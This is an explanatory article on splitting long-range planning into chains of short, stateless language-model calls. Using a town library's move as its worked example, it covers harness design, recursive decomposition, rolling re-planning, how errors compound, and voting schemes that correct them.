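# Long-range planning with chains of short, separate language model calls

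## What does it mean to plan far ahead with short, separate model calls?

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. People mostly use language models for jobs that take seconds or minutes, but they increasingly want help with projects that run for months, such as building a large piece of software, conducting a research programme or opening a new facility. One approach is to keep a single session going and give the model the project's history at every step. Another is to split the project into many short runs of the model. Each run does one limited piece of work and ends, and ordinary software stores the result and passes on whatever the next run needs. Together, these short runs can produce and revise a plan that covers years.

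### What happens in one call

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into numbers. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes how software turns the input text, or prompt, into tokens, the model produces new tokens one at a time, and software turns these back into text. At each step, the model computes a probability distribution over the next token given all the tokens before it, written P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁). The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can yield different outputs.

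A model's weights are the numbers that determine these probabilities. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them, so a model that has just processed a thousand-page contract keeps no trace of it. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a framework for describing systems built around language models, calls the models "stateless" because nothing persists from one call to the next. When a chatbot refers back to something the user wrote ten minutes ago, it can do so because software has pasted the earlier conversation into the new prompt.

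The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account in one call, and Bolin points out that the output counts towards it as well as the input. A larger window only postpones running out of space. Osmani, in the practitioner's essay *Long-running Agents*, writes that even a window of one million tokens fills up, and that a model's performance degrades well before the hard limit.

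A *bounded call* is one run of a language model with a fixed input, a limited task and a definite end. The model itself retains no information from the run afterward.

### The basic loop

Since the model keeps nothing, something else has to. *Carried state* is whatever sits in storage outside the model and goes into a later call: a plan, notes, files, a log of what has happened. The *harness* is the ordinary software that chooses which call comes next, assembles its prompt and handles its output. A set of bounded calls in which the output of some becomes the input of others is a *chain*. In its simplest form the harness runs a loop like this one:

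```
state = read(storage)               # goal, plan so far, notes, log

while not finished(state):
    task   = choose_next_task(state)
    prompt = build_prompt(task, relevant_parts(state))
    output = call_model(prompt)     # one bounded call

    if check(output):
        state = add_result(state, output)
    else:
        state = note_failure(state, output)

    write(storage, state)
```

For example, a charity might want to open a clinic in eighteen months. The carried state begins with the goal, the budget and a few facts about the site. One call receives this state and lists the permits the clinic will need. The check might be a few lines of code that confirm every permit has a deadline and a cost, a second model call that looks for omissions, or a person who knows the local rules. If the list passes, the harness stores it, and another call uses it to draft a timetable. If the list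 fails, the harness records why and tries again. It should also stop after a set number of failures and alert a person.

The same loop in symbols makes the role of memory exact. Let *sₜ* be the carried state before call *t*, *xₜ* the prompt and *yₜ* the output. Then

- *xₜ = g(sₜ)*: the harness builds the prompt from the state;
- *yₜ ~ P(· | xₜ)*: the model produces an output at random from its distribution, given that prompt;
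- *sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, yₜ)*: the harness updates the state.

If the model's weights are fixed, something that first came up in call 3 can affect call 10 only if *u* stored it and *g* later selected it, or if an intermediate call passed on some consequence of it. This holds only if "state" includes everything a later call might read. If call 3 can edit a shared folder or send an email, and call 10 can open that folder or receive the reply, then the folder and the mailbox are also carried state, even if the designer didn't intend them to be.

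Sumers and colleagues describe a single call in nearly the same way. The software fills a template from stored variables, then parses the model's output back into variables. They also distinguish prompt chains, where a programmer fixes the sequence of calls in advance, from language agents, where the results of actions in the outside world feed into the next call. The loop above can be either, depending on whether `choose_next_task` works through a fixed list or looks at what has just happened.

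### How this differs from a persistent agent

A *persistent agent* is a system that pursues one task through a single continuing history that it can consult at every step. It, too, is usually built as a chain of model calls.

Codex is one example, which Bolin describes in detail. When a user asks for a change to some code, the harness sends the request to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that displays a file. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the earlier prompt and sends the whole thing back. This can happen hundreds of times before the user gets an answer. Each request is stateless, so continuity comes from the resent text, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. If each of 200 tool uses adds 1,000 tokens, the last prompt holds about 200,000 tokens,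 but the harness has sent around 20 million in total. OpenAI reduces the computation needed by reusing earlier results for the repeated text, a technique known as prompt caching.

So a persistent agent of this type is also a chain of calls, one that passes the complete transcript from each call to the next. It differs from a chain of bounded calls only in how much of the earlier history goes into the next call and how much work a session does before the harness cuts it off.

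Many real systems fall between a persistent agent and a chain of bounded calls. When a Codex session grows past a threshold, the harness performs *compaction*, replacing the history with a shorter list of items that represents it, and the session continues. A harness can also perform a *reset*, ending one session and starting another with only the carried state. Anthropic's engineers, quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*, describe long-running agents as working in discrete sessions, each of which "begins with no memory of what came before". Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service for long-running agents in which a log of every event is stored outside both the harness and the context window. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. The harness can also fetch selected parts of the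 log and rework them before they enter a prompt. A developer could therefore use the same log to run something close to a persistent agent, by loading nearly all of it each time, or something close to a chain of bounded calls, by loading a one-page extract.

The two terms are still useful for the ends of the range. A twenty-minute session with one assignment, a written result and a definite end looks like a single bounded call from the outside, even if the harness made fifty requests within it. A session that runs for three weeks by repeatedly compacting its context is much closer to a persistent agent. A session's position on the range affects what its later prompts contain. With a full transcript, the five-hundredth prompt still includes the abandoned ideas, mistakes and passing remarks of the first hour, while with a one-page brief it includes what a person or program judged worth keeping.

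### Three lengths of time

Talk of "long-range planning" tends to run together three durations that can vary independently:

- the *plan's horizon*: how far into the future the plan reaches;
- the *planning time*: how long the process that produces the plan runs;
- the *execution time*: how long the process that carries the plan out runs.

In 2023 K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, remarked that proposing a long-term plan can itself be a short-term task. For the clinic, a model receives the goal, the budget and the list of permits, and within a minute or so it returns a month-by-month plan with an eighteen-month horizon. The call ends before the builders, nurses and charity staff who will do the work have read the plan. Planning can also take longer than the task. For example, engineers may spend years planning a spacecraft landing that takes minutes.

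A single model call can write a ten-year plan without pursuing anything for ten years, though people easily assume that whatever made the plan must have done so. The people who use the plan need not pursue anything for that long either. Drexler (2019) noted in *Reframing Superintelligence* that decision makers normally revise long-term strategies as circumstances and preferences change, so adopting such a strategy need not entail a long-term commitment.

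But a plan from a single call can draw only on the model's training and the prompt. Something unforeseen will happen, such as the landlord pulling out in month four or the licensing office changing its forms, and someone will have to plan again. A serious eighteen-month plan therefore needs many short planning calls spread over the eighteen months. No model has to run between calls. The harness can wait for a date or an incoming letter, then read the stored plan and make the next call. The shortness of the calls doesn't settle the harder question of whether a series of them can end up pursuing an aim of its own that no single call contains.

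Drexler describes planning tasks as ones that relate means to ends. *Planning*, in that sense, is deciding what work to do, in what order and with what resources, and revising those decisions as results come in. *Execution* is doing the planned work, such as ordering equipment, running an experiment or writing the third chapter of a manual that is already outlined. Sumers and colleagues make the same distinction in each turn of their loop, where a planning stage proposes and evaluates possible actions and an execution stage applies the one selected. A single call can do some of both, such as when it outputs finished code and a revised list of next steps. A chain can also stop at planning and leave all of the execution to people.

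### Where the idea came from

Drexler's 2019 report, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, responded to the then-standard picture of advanced AI as a single rational agent with goals that extend indefinitely into the future. He proposed thinking instead about AI services, systems that deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His model case was language translation. A translation system turns one text into another and stops. Broad knowledge of history or chemistry would improve its translations, but it doesn't need a strategy to do the task. Planning seems less safe, because a system that designs complicated machinery has to model the world and talk to people about what they want. Drexler responded by dividing the design task among components. One talks with the client, another turns loose descriptions into formal specifications, and a core process generates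 candidate designs and tests them in simulation. A shared library, which in present terms is carried state, stores results for later projects.

A separate line of work started from human workers. Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, asked whether people could solve hard problems through small contributions from individuals who "don't know the big picture". In the thought experiment behind the project, described in Ought's *Factored Cognition*, you have fifteen minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has fifteen minutes. That gives 25 hours of thinking. If each copy can delegate to 100 more, the second layer adds 2,500 hours, though no individual works for longer than fifteen minutes. Ought wanted to train models on records of such work, an idea it took from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In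 *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tried a version in which combined solutions to easier subproblems supply the training signal for harder ones, and reported that it worked in algorithmic environments. The work with human participants moved slowly. In July 2018, Ought's *Progress update* listed two software prototypes and only informal trials with single users, and it left open how much harder it becomes to divide up a problem when the workers are truly isolated from one another. By 2022 Ought had turned to language models. The tutorial version of Ought's *Factored Cognition* calls programs that describe how to break down a task "recipes", and *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) applied this kind of program to science questions. Its decompositions helped mostly because the model made better use of long texts.

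Drexler returned to the subject in 2023, once capable language models existed. In an essay on what he called open agencies, he contrasted a unitary agent, which both plans and acts, with an arrangement in which separate systems propose, select and carry out plans. In a companion proposal, role architectures, language models fill such roles in short, self-contained tasks. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, his retrospective on the 2019 report, Drexler admitted that he had expected many specialised systems, whereas one general model turned out to provide very different services. He also wrote there that persistent memory is "strictly optional". He conceded that language models might make general agents more directly accessible than he had thought, and that people would probably build them despite the alternatives. Codex and Anthropic's managed agents suggest that he was right about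 this last point, although both assemble their long-running agents out of separate calls.

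## How is a long task divided into calls?

Suppose a town library with 60,000 books has twelve months to move before the lease on its old building ends. The council has set aside $500,000 for the move. It has promised that the library will close for no more than three weeks, and that students will have somewhere to study throughout month ten, when the local schools hold exams.

A developer can use four main methods to divide the planning of this move into short model calls. The methods differ in who decides what the pieces are and in how much is known about the project at that point.

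### A program fixes the division in advance

In the simplest method, a programmer writes the subtasks, their order and every prompt into the harness before any call runs, leaving gaps in the prompts for the facts of the case. The harness takes those facts as input, produces a set of completed pieces, and stops at the end of the list.

For the library, the programmer might write eight calls. Seven of them cover legal deadlines, shelving, building work, the transport of the books, staff, computers and public notices, and the eighth merges the results. The shelving prompt could be as short as this:

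```
The library owns 60,000 volumes. Allow 30 volumes per metre of
shelf, and leave one fifth of every shelf empty for new books.
How many metres of shelf does the building need?
Return one number and the calculation.
```

The answer is 2,500 metres. A model can work that out without knowing that the library is moving.

*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) describes such designs as directed graphs without loops. Each node is a model call or a tool, and each arrow carries an output to the node that needs it. A node can run once all the nodes pointing to it have finished. In the library's case, the calls on legal deadlines and shelving can start immediately, while the call on transport must wait for the building dates. Since the graph has no loops, the number of calls is known before the run begins.

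Dividing a task also requires choosing how many steps each call handles. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) divides a task of *s* steps into *s/m* calls of *m* steps each. When *m = s*, a single call does the whole task. The researchers tested the other extreme, *m = 1*, where each step gets its own call, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which disks move between three pegs and no disk may rest on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the system made over a million moves without an error, with the help of repeated votes on each move.

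The puzzle suits this method unusually well because every move has the same form and the steps can be defined in advance. A town that moves its library once in forty years has no tested list of steps to put in the program, though a company that moves fifty libraries a year might come close to having one.

### One call writes the plan and others carry it out

The harness can instead have a model write the list. A planning call receives the goal and the facts, and returns numbered items, each with a note of which earlier items it relies on. The harness then makes one call per item, with a prompt that contains the goal in one sentence, the item, and the outputs of the items it relies on. The run ends when every item is done, or when one item has failed its check a set number of times, in which case the harness alerts a person.

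For the library, the planning call might return seven items:

| Months | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Survey the new building, hire a builder, order shelves, book movers |
| 3–5 | Repair the floor and wiring |
| 6 | Shelves arrive |
| 7 | Fit the shelves |
| 8 | Close for three weeks, move the books, reopen |
| 9–10 | Fix faults, keep the new study room open for the exams |
| 11–12 | Clear the old building and return the keys |

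That makes eight calls, one for the plan and one for each of the seven items. The last seven draft the builder's contract, the shelf order and the notice to readers, and people do the rest, including moving the books.

This method grew out of two prompting techniques. In least-to-most prompting, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model first reduces a question to a list of easier ones and then answers them in order, with the earlier answers added to each new prompt. In plan-and-solve prompting, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, the prompt instructs the model to devise a plan and then carry it out. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a study of how models execute long sequences of moves, points out that such techniques typically run inside one response, with the full reasoning in view. A chain of bounded calls also divides the task, but the calls don't share their full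 reasoning, so later calls have no access to anything the planning call leaves out of its list.

The method's weakness is its timing. The planning call settles all seven items in month one, when nobody has yet looked under the floor.

### Each call answers its question or splits it

In recursive division, a call receives a question and a few facts, and either answers the question or returns a handful of smaller ones. Each smaller question goes to a new call that does the same, so no call has to lay out the whole project. A branch stops when a call answers directly or when it reaches a depth limit set by the harness. Each level then combines the answers from the level below.

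Here is part of the tree for the library, with a four-way split and a limit of three levels below the top:

```
How should the library move within twelve months?      depth 0:  1 call
├─ How do we get the new building ready?               depth 1:  4 calls
│  ├─ What shelving do we need, and by when?           depth 2: 16 calls
│  │  ├─ How many metres of shelf?                     depth 3: 64 calls
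│  │  ├─ Where can the floor bear the weight?
│  │  ├─ Which suppliers can deliver by month 6?
│  │  └─ What must be in place before fitting starts?
│  ├─ What wiring do we need?
│  ├─ What do the fire and access rules require?
│  └─ What furniture and signs do we need?
├─ How do we move the books?
├─ How do staff and services keep going?
└─ How do we handle money, contracts and notices?
```

The full tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 calls. In general, a tree that splits *b* ways down to depth *d* has (*b*ᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(*b* − 1) calls, so a ten-way split to the same depth would take 1,111. The total of 85 assumes that ordinary software merges the answers. If a model merges them instead, each of the 21 questions above the bottom row needs a second call, and the total rises to 106.

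Few of these calls need to run at the same time. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the process as a stack of frames, where each frame holds the text for one question. The model reads only the top frame, and when it finishes, it passes only the answer to the frame below. If the library's tree runs one question at a time, the stack never holds more than four frames. If the harness instead runs all the questions on a level at once, the tree takes only a few rounds.

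Ought's work on factored cognition, the thought experiment with fifteen-minute workers, depends on this method. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, an account of one of its experiments, defines the aim as recursive division into sub-tasks that are "self-contained", meaning someone can solve them without knowing about the larger task. This is stricter than the way an ordinary company divides work. The engineers who design a car's battery, for example, know they are building a car even though they have never seen most of the other drawings.

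Paul Christiano, whose ideas Ought drew on, had described an idealised version in 2016. He named it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name contains itself. A person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers any subquestion exactly as that person would, if the person had the same machine. With a depth limit, the definition becomes

- HCH₀(*q*) = the person's own answer to *q*;
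- HCHₙ(*q*) = the person's answer to *q* when HCHₙ₋₁ is available for subquestions.

With *n* = 3 and four subquestions each time, this is the library's tree, with a copy of the same person at each of the 85 nodes. In practice, a model trained to imitate people would replace the copies. One reader of the Relay account says the approach is appealing because training examples of what someone does in ten minutes are far easier to collect than examples of what someone does in ten years. Whether HCH could work as well as other ways of building capable systems depends on whether hard problems can be divided into ten-minute pieces.

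In the best-known recent version, the model writes code that does the splitting. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store a long text as a variable in a Python session instead of in the prompt. The top-level model is given only the text's length, a short opening extract and instructions for reaching the rest. It writes code to inspect the text, split it and call a model on the pieces, if necessary in a loop of thousands of calls. The model then receives a short extract of the code's printed output and writes more code, repeating this until the code sets a variable named Final.

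Zhang and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5, which handed its sub-calls to the smaller GPT-5-mini, and with the open model Qwen3-Coder. One task asked about pairs of entries in a long list, so that an answer required comparing nearly every entry with every other. Another asked multiple-choice questions about large collections of code. The scores are out of 100:

| Model and task | Text placed in the prompt | Python session, no sub-calls | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
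|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5, code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, code | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

The list in the pairs task was about 32,000 tokens long, which fits easily into GPT-5's context window, so lack of room doesn't explain the score of 0.1. Letting the model handle the text with code, without any recursion, produced more than half of the improvement. On a third task, which required searching a thousand documents, an ordinary coding agent that kept the documents in a file scored 94.0, slightly higher than every recursive version. Recursion clearly helped GPT-5 on the pairs task, although that test had only 20 questions. Extra depth mostly made Qwen3-Coder perform worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its frequent syntax errors,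 which the sub-calls then repeated at their own level.

The typical recursive run cost less than putting the whole text into one prompt, but a few runs that had trouble reaching an answer raised the average cost above that of the single prompt. If the model controls how often the text is split, the harness should therefore cap the number of calls as well as the recursion depth.

### One step, then a new plan

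Rolling planning assumes that the plan will turn out wrong. Each planning call receives the goal, the limits, the current plan and a record of what has happened so far. It returns one action to take now and a revised plan for the rest. A person or another call carries out the action, the harness records the result, and a new planning call starts from there. The loop stops when the library has moved, when the time or money runs out, or when a planning call finds no way to meet the limits and passes the problem to a person.

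In month five, the library's builder lifts the old floor, finds damp, and asks for two more months. The next prompt might contain:

```
GOAL      Move the library and return the old keys by the end
          of month 12.
LIMITS    Close for at most 3 weeks. Keep a study room open for
          all of month 10. Spend at most $500,000.
DONE      We hired a builder, ordered shelves for month 6 and
          booked movers for month 8.
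NEWS      The floor is damp. It will be ready at the end of month 7.
OLD PLAN  6 shelves arrive; 7 fit them; 8 move the books;
          9-10 fix faults, exams; 11-12 clear the old building.
TASK      Name the one thing to do now. Then revise the plan,
          changing only what the news requires.
```

A better plan keeps the old building open through month ten, so that the three-week closure doesn't fall in the middle of the exams. The shelves arrive in month eight and go up in month nine, the books move in the first three weeks of month eleven, and the staff clear the old building in month twelve. Delaying the shelves and the move by two months, while still clearing the old building in months eleven and twelve, would put the closure in month ten. The immediate step is to call the shelf supplier, because 2,500 metres of shelving are due next month at a building with no floor. The new plan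 has no spare month left, and the librarian should know this before agreeing to it.

With one planning call and one drafting call each month, the year takes 24 calls, and the damp floor adds a twenty-fifth.

The other methods handle the discovery of the damp floor less well. The fixed program can respond only if its author anticipated a damp floor. If a single early call wrote the plan, the call for month six will still draft delivery instructions for the shelves unless the harness has a rule for reopening the plan. In the recursive tree, the branch about the building contains 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 calls, and the harness can rerun those and then merge again at the top. But the movers' booking also depends on the floor and is in a different branch, so the harness needs a record of which answers relied on which dates to find it.

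Looking ahead can also improve the next step. Pushkin and Abbé studied Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of *n* pieces swap places along a line in (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. With a separate call for every move, models repeatedly got the same few moves wrong, and later calls could not undo them. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model work out eight moves at a time wherever its first attempts disagreed, but still commit to only one. With this method, OpenAI's o4-mini solved puzzles up to *n* = 13, which takes 195 moves, whereas one isolated call per move failed beyond *n* = 11. The prompts included the winning strategy, so the method helped the model carry out a plan, not devise one. Looking ahead may also help with tasks such as booking movers, because a bad step often looks fine until one tries to continue from it.

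Rolling planning can introduce needless changes because each new plan is a new random sample. For example, a model may switch suppliers in month four even though nothing relevant has changed. The instruction to change only what new information requires is meant to prevent this. Developers can also combine the methods, such as by sending one hard item from a rolling plan to a recursive tree.

### Where division breaks down

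Some parts of a task can't be decided separately. For example, the best position for the shelves depends on where the sockets are, and vice versa. Two isolated calls can return layouts that are each sensible but don't fit together. The harness can run one call first and include its answer in the other's prompt, but then the first decision constrains the second without taking it into account. Or the harness can keep both questions together in a single call.

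Other problems don't belong to any single piece. If each of the four main branches reasonably plans to spend 30% of the budget, the plan exceeds the budget by 20%. Safety margins also accumulate. If every bottom-level call adds 10% to its estimate, and the calls at each of the next two levels add 10% to the totals they receive, the final estimate is about a third too high (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). Similarly, a call that books movers will take the exam promise into account only if its prompt includes it.

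Ought's experiments with people show how much dividing a task can slow it down. Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten participants, who mostly answered reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance test. They worked on small pieces, generally for 90 seconds at a time. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. They finished only a few, though Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with longer sessions. In a parallel experiment, Relay, each participant worked on a programming puzzle for ten minutes and then left notes for a stranger. After 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, they had solved four. Ought didn't blame division alone, because some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles by themselves either. One participant recalled in the discussion of *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that reading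 the problem and the earlier attempts sometimes took the whole ten minutes. Relay worked best when the notes named a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

By 2019 Ought had stopped asking people to divide tasks and was asking them to divide the checking of other people's answers. Its *What we do and why* (2019) explains that interesting tasks had needed extremely large trees. The checking trees also grew, and one ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 22 participants, without reaching an answer.

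The clearest evidence about missing context comes from a later experiment by Ought (2020), in which experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and built small arguments for claims about them, some true and some false. Other people judged single steps of these arguments without seeing the review or the other steps, and a claim passed only if every step did. With the settings that worked best in hindsight, this procedure judged 34 of 49 claims correctly. It accepted one of the 25 false claims and rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Other settings did little better than guessing.

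One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, based on quotations that referred to the characters as "kids" and "brats". Anyone who had read the whole review would have known that the characters were immature adults, but the evidence was scattered across the text and no short quotation could convey it. In another review, a paragraph describing the plot is positive as a whole, though no single sentence in it says much about the film's quality. Similarly, a head librarian may know her town well enough to be sure that older readers won't come back after a badly handled closure, but be unable to explain why in the four lines that a prompt allows.

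Models read faster than Ought's volunteers, and a hundred copies of one model have the same skills, so the overhead should shrink. The costs that Zhang and colleagues report suggest that it has, but faster reading doesn't help when the prompt leaves out a fact the model needs.

### Who makes the division, and can a model do it alone?

Choosing how to divide the task may be the hardest part. Meyerson and colleagues took the steps of their puzzle as given, and describe how to find good divisions automatically as an open question. Ought hoped its participants would learn to divide questions well by playing many rounds, but they didn't, and Ought's own staff found it difficult too. Liu and colleagues observe that practitioners mostly design such systems by intuition, and recommend borrowing from psychology and classical computer science instead. One of their examples is a planner with separate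 modules for six roles: splitting the task, proposing actions, looking for errors, predicting results, evaluating them and coordinating the other modules.

Early language models were very bad at dividing problems into steps. In 2019 Ought trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on examples of people breaking down numerical questions, such as how much all the world's beards weigh. Its steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. In 2024, when models were much better, Kambhampati and colleagues still argued that models could neither produce valid plans reliably nor check their own. They proposed using a model to suggest plans and external programs to check them. The checkers list a plan's faults, and the harness sends these back to the model until a plan passes or the attempts run out.

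For the library, much of that checking is simple. If task *i* starts at time *sᵢ*, lasts *dᵢ* months and costs *cᵢ*, a few lines of code can confirm that

- *sⱼ* ≥ *sᵢ* + *dᵢ* whenever task *j* needs task *i* to be finished;
- *sᵢ* + *dᵢ* ≤ 12 for every task, counting from the start of month one;
- the costs *cᵢ* sum to no more than $500,000.

A plan that passes these rules might still be a bad one. The obvious revision for the damp floor moves the books in month ten and clears the old building by the end of month twelve. It passes all three rules if the costs don't change, and fails only if someone adds a rule about the exams. This kind of checker also can't determine whether the floor will be dry.

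Results from 2025 and 2026 are more favourable to models than Kambhampati's assessment, but they are mixed. On the puzzles that Pushkin and Abbé discuss, earlier researchers had found that giving models the winning strategy barely improved their results, and that the same models could write a program that solved the whole puzzle. The models apparently had the right method but made mistakes carrying it out. However, many textbooks give the solution to the Towers of Hanoi, while nobody has published one for this library. Liu and colleagues report that the six-role planner did well on PlanBench, a standard set of planning problems, but it included a module that looked for errors, so the model wasn't planning unaided.

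The most direct evidence on dividing comes from Zhang and colleagues, who gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a set of hard problems built from parts that depend on one another. It solved 38.7% of them when answering in the ordinary way, 50.6% as a recursive model that chose its own divisions, and 65.6% as a recursive model with hints about how to divide. Without hints, recursion raised its score on chess problems from 36.6% to 93.0%, but lowered it from 26.0% to 5.6% on mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% on computer science. With hints, it scored 32.0% on mathematics and 46.0% on computer science. GPT-5.2 could evidently solve many of the pieces when a problem was divided suitably, but often failed to find a suitable division by itself. These problems had definite answers, whereas a year-long project in a real town offers far fewer chances to notice that the pieces are wrong.

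Zhang and colleagues also found that the first division a model tries strongly influences the final result, even though models often recover from a poor one. Worked examples in the prompt improved that first attempt, even when they came from unrelated tasks. This suggests having a person check the first division. The librarian can't review 85 calls, but she can read the four questions at the top of the tree in a minute, and she is the most likely to notice that none of them mentions the exams.

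## How do errors accumulate over a chain, and how are they corrected?

Suppose a chain succeeds only if every step is right, and each step is right with probability *p*, regardless of the earlier steps. The probability that all *t* steps are right is then *pᵗ*. If each of the 85 calls in the library's tree is right 99% of the time, the whole tree is right only about 43% of the time (0.99⁸⁵ ≈ 0.43).

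To find the length at which success falls to one half, set *pᵗ* = 0.5 and take logarithms:

*t* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

| Chance that one step is right | Steps at which success falls to one half |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 7 |
| 0.99 | about 69 |
| 0.999 | about 693 |
| 0.9999 | about 6,931 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a model complete a chain about ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests therefore understate progress. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step looks small on a test of single questions, but it raises the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing from 69 to 693. To have the same chance of finishing a million-step puzzle like the one in the previous section, a model could make only about one error in 1.5 million steps.

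The formula underestimates the chance of success for many real projects because it treats every error as fatal. For example, if a call puts the wrong opening hours in a notice to readers, a librarian will probably correct them. But the formula can also overestimate the chance of success, because it treats *p* as constant, and a model's error rate can rise as the work goes on.

### Errors that lead to more errors

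Sinha and colleagues measured this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns common five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. If "apple" is assigned 40 and "chair" is assigned −15, the correct replies to "apple" and then "chair" are 40 and 25.

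The experiment tested open models with 4 to 32 billion weights from two families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3, which answered without writing out any working. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

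Part of the decline came from individual turns becoming less accurate. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, and this accuracy also fell over time. The growing length of the conversation could explain the fall, or the model's earlier mistakes could be making new ones more likely, an effect called *self-conditioning*.

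To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still below its starting level, so length caused part of the drop. This part was smaller for larger models, and models with more than 200 billion weights, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But accuracy dropped further as the share of errors in the history rose, even for the largest models. One plausible reason is that language models learn in training to produce likely continuations of a text, and the likely continuation of a list full of mistakes is another mistake.

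With reasoning switched on, however, the Qwen3 models wrote out intermediate working before they answered, and they were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers during training, may have weakened the models' tendency to continue whatever is in the context. The second is that the software removed the working from previous turns, and the models didn't refer to earlier answers in their new working.

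For ordinary models, removing earlier turns from the prompt reduced self-conditioning, while telling the model to check its own answers didn't fully solve it. A chain of bounded calls removes earlier turns by design. If each call receives only the current total and the next word, it has no record of earlier mistakes to continue. This isolation keeps the error rate from rising, but it doesn't repair existing errors, because a wrong total still passes to the next call.

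*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes on an even simpler task, in which the model writes down a counter at every step, reads it back and adds one. The counter stayed accurate where the running total had failed, probably because the total also requires a lookup and a two-digit addition each time. But inserting blocks of other text into the context reduced the counter's accuracy far more than the model's accuracy on the current item. The paper contrasts this written counter with a 2026 experiment by Pai and Xian, in which models carried a state through 196 dependent tool calls and lost track of a round number that they never wrote down. A harness can avoid this problem by keeping the count itself.

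*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested whether models remain reliable on a problem after exposure to earlier mistakes. Each model attempted each problem 50 times with wrong answers in the context and 50 times without. On spatial reasoning problems with two earlier wrong answers in the model's turns of the conversation, the rank correlation between the two accuracies was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A correlation of 1 would mean that the problems kept the same order of difficulty for a model. GPT-4.1's accuracy on a problem without wrong answers in the context predicted almost nothing about its accuracy with them. The correlations don't measure how far accuracy fell, so the other two models may also have lost accuracy despite their higher figures.

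### Voting on each step

Isolating each step in its own short call also means that repeating it takes little compute, so the harness can send the same prompt several times and compare the answers. MAKER, the system Meyerson and colleagues built for the million-move result, does this at every step. It collects answers until one has *k* more votes than any other, then accepts that answer and moves on.

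The chance that the right answer wins has a simple formula if there is only one wrong answer. Each vote is right with probability *p* and wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Suppose an answer wins when it leads by *k* = 3 votes, and the votes arrive as right, wrong, right, right, right. The right answer wins, and this sequence has probability *p*⁴(1 − *p*). Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − *p*)⁴*p*. Dividing the second probability by the first gives ((1 − *p*)/*p*)³.

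Every winning sequence has a mirror image like this. Since the winner always has exactly *k* more votes than the loser, the ratio is always ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ. The vote eventually ends one way or the other, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and therefore

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

For a task with *s* steps and one step per call, the chance of no error at all is this number raised to the power *s*. With *p* = 0.99, the ratio (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/99, and the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle give the following results:

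| Margin *k* | Chance of committing to a wrong answer at one step | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the voting margin from three to four requires about a third more calls and nearly triples the chance of success. With a margin of three, the expected number of errors over the whole puzzle is slightly more than one, so success is still unlikely. With a margin of four, the expected number is 99 times smaller.

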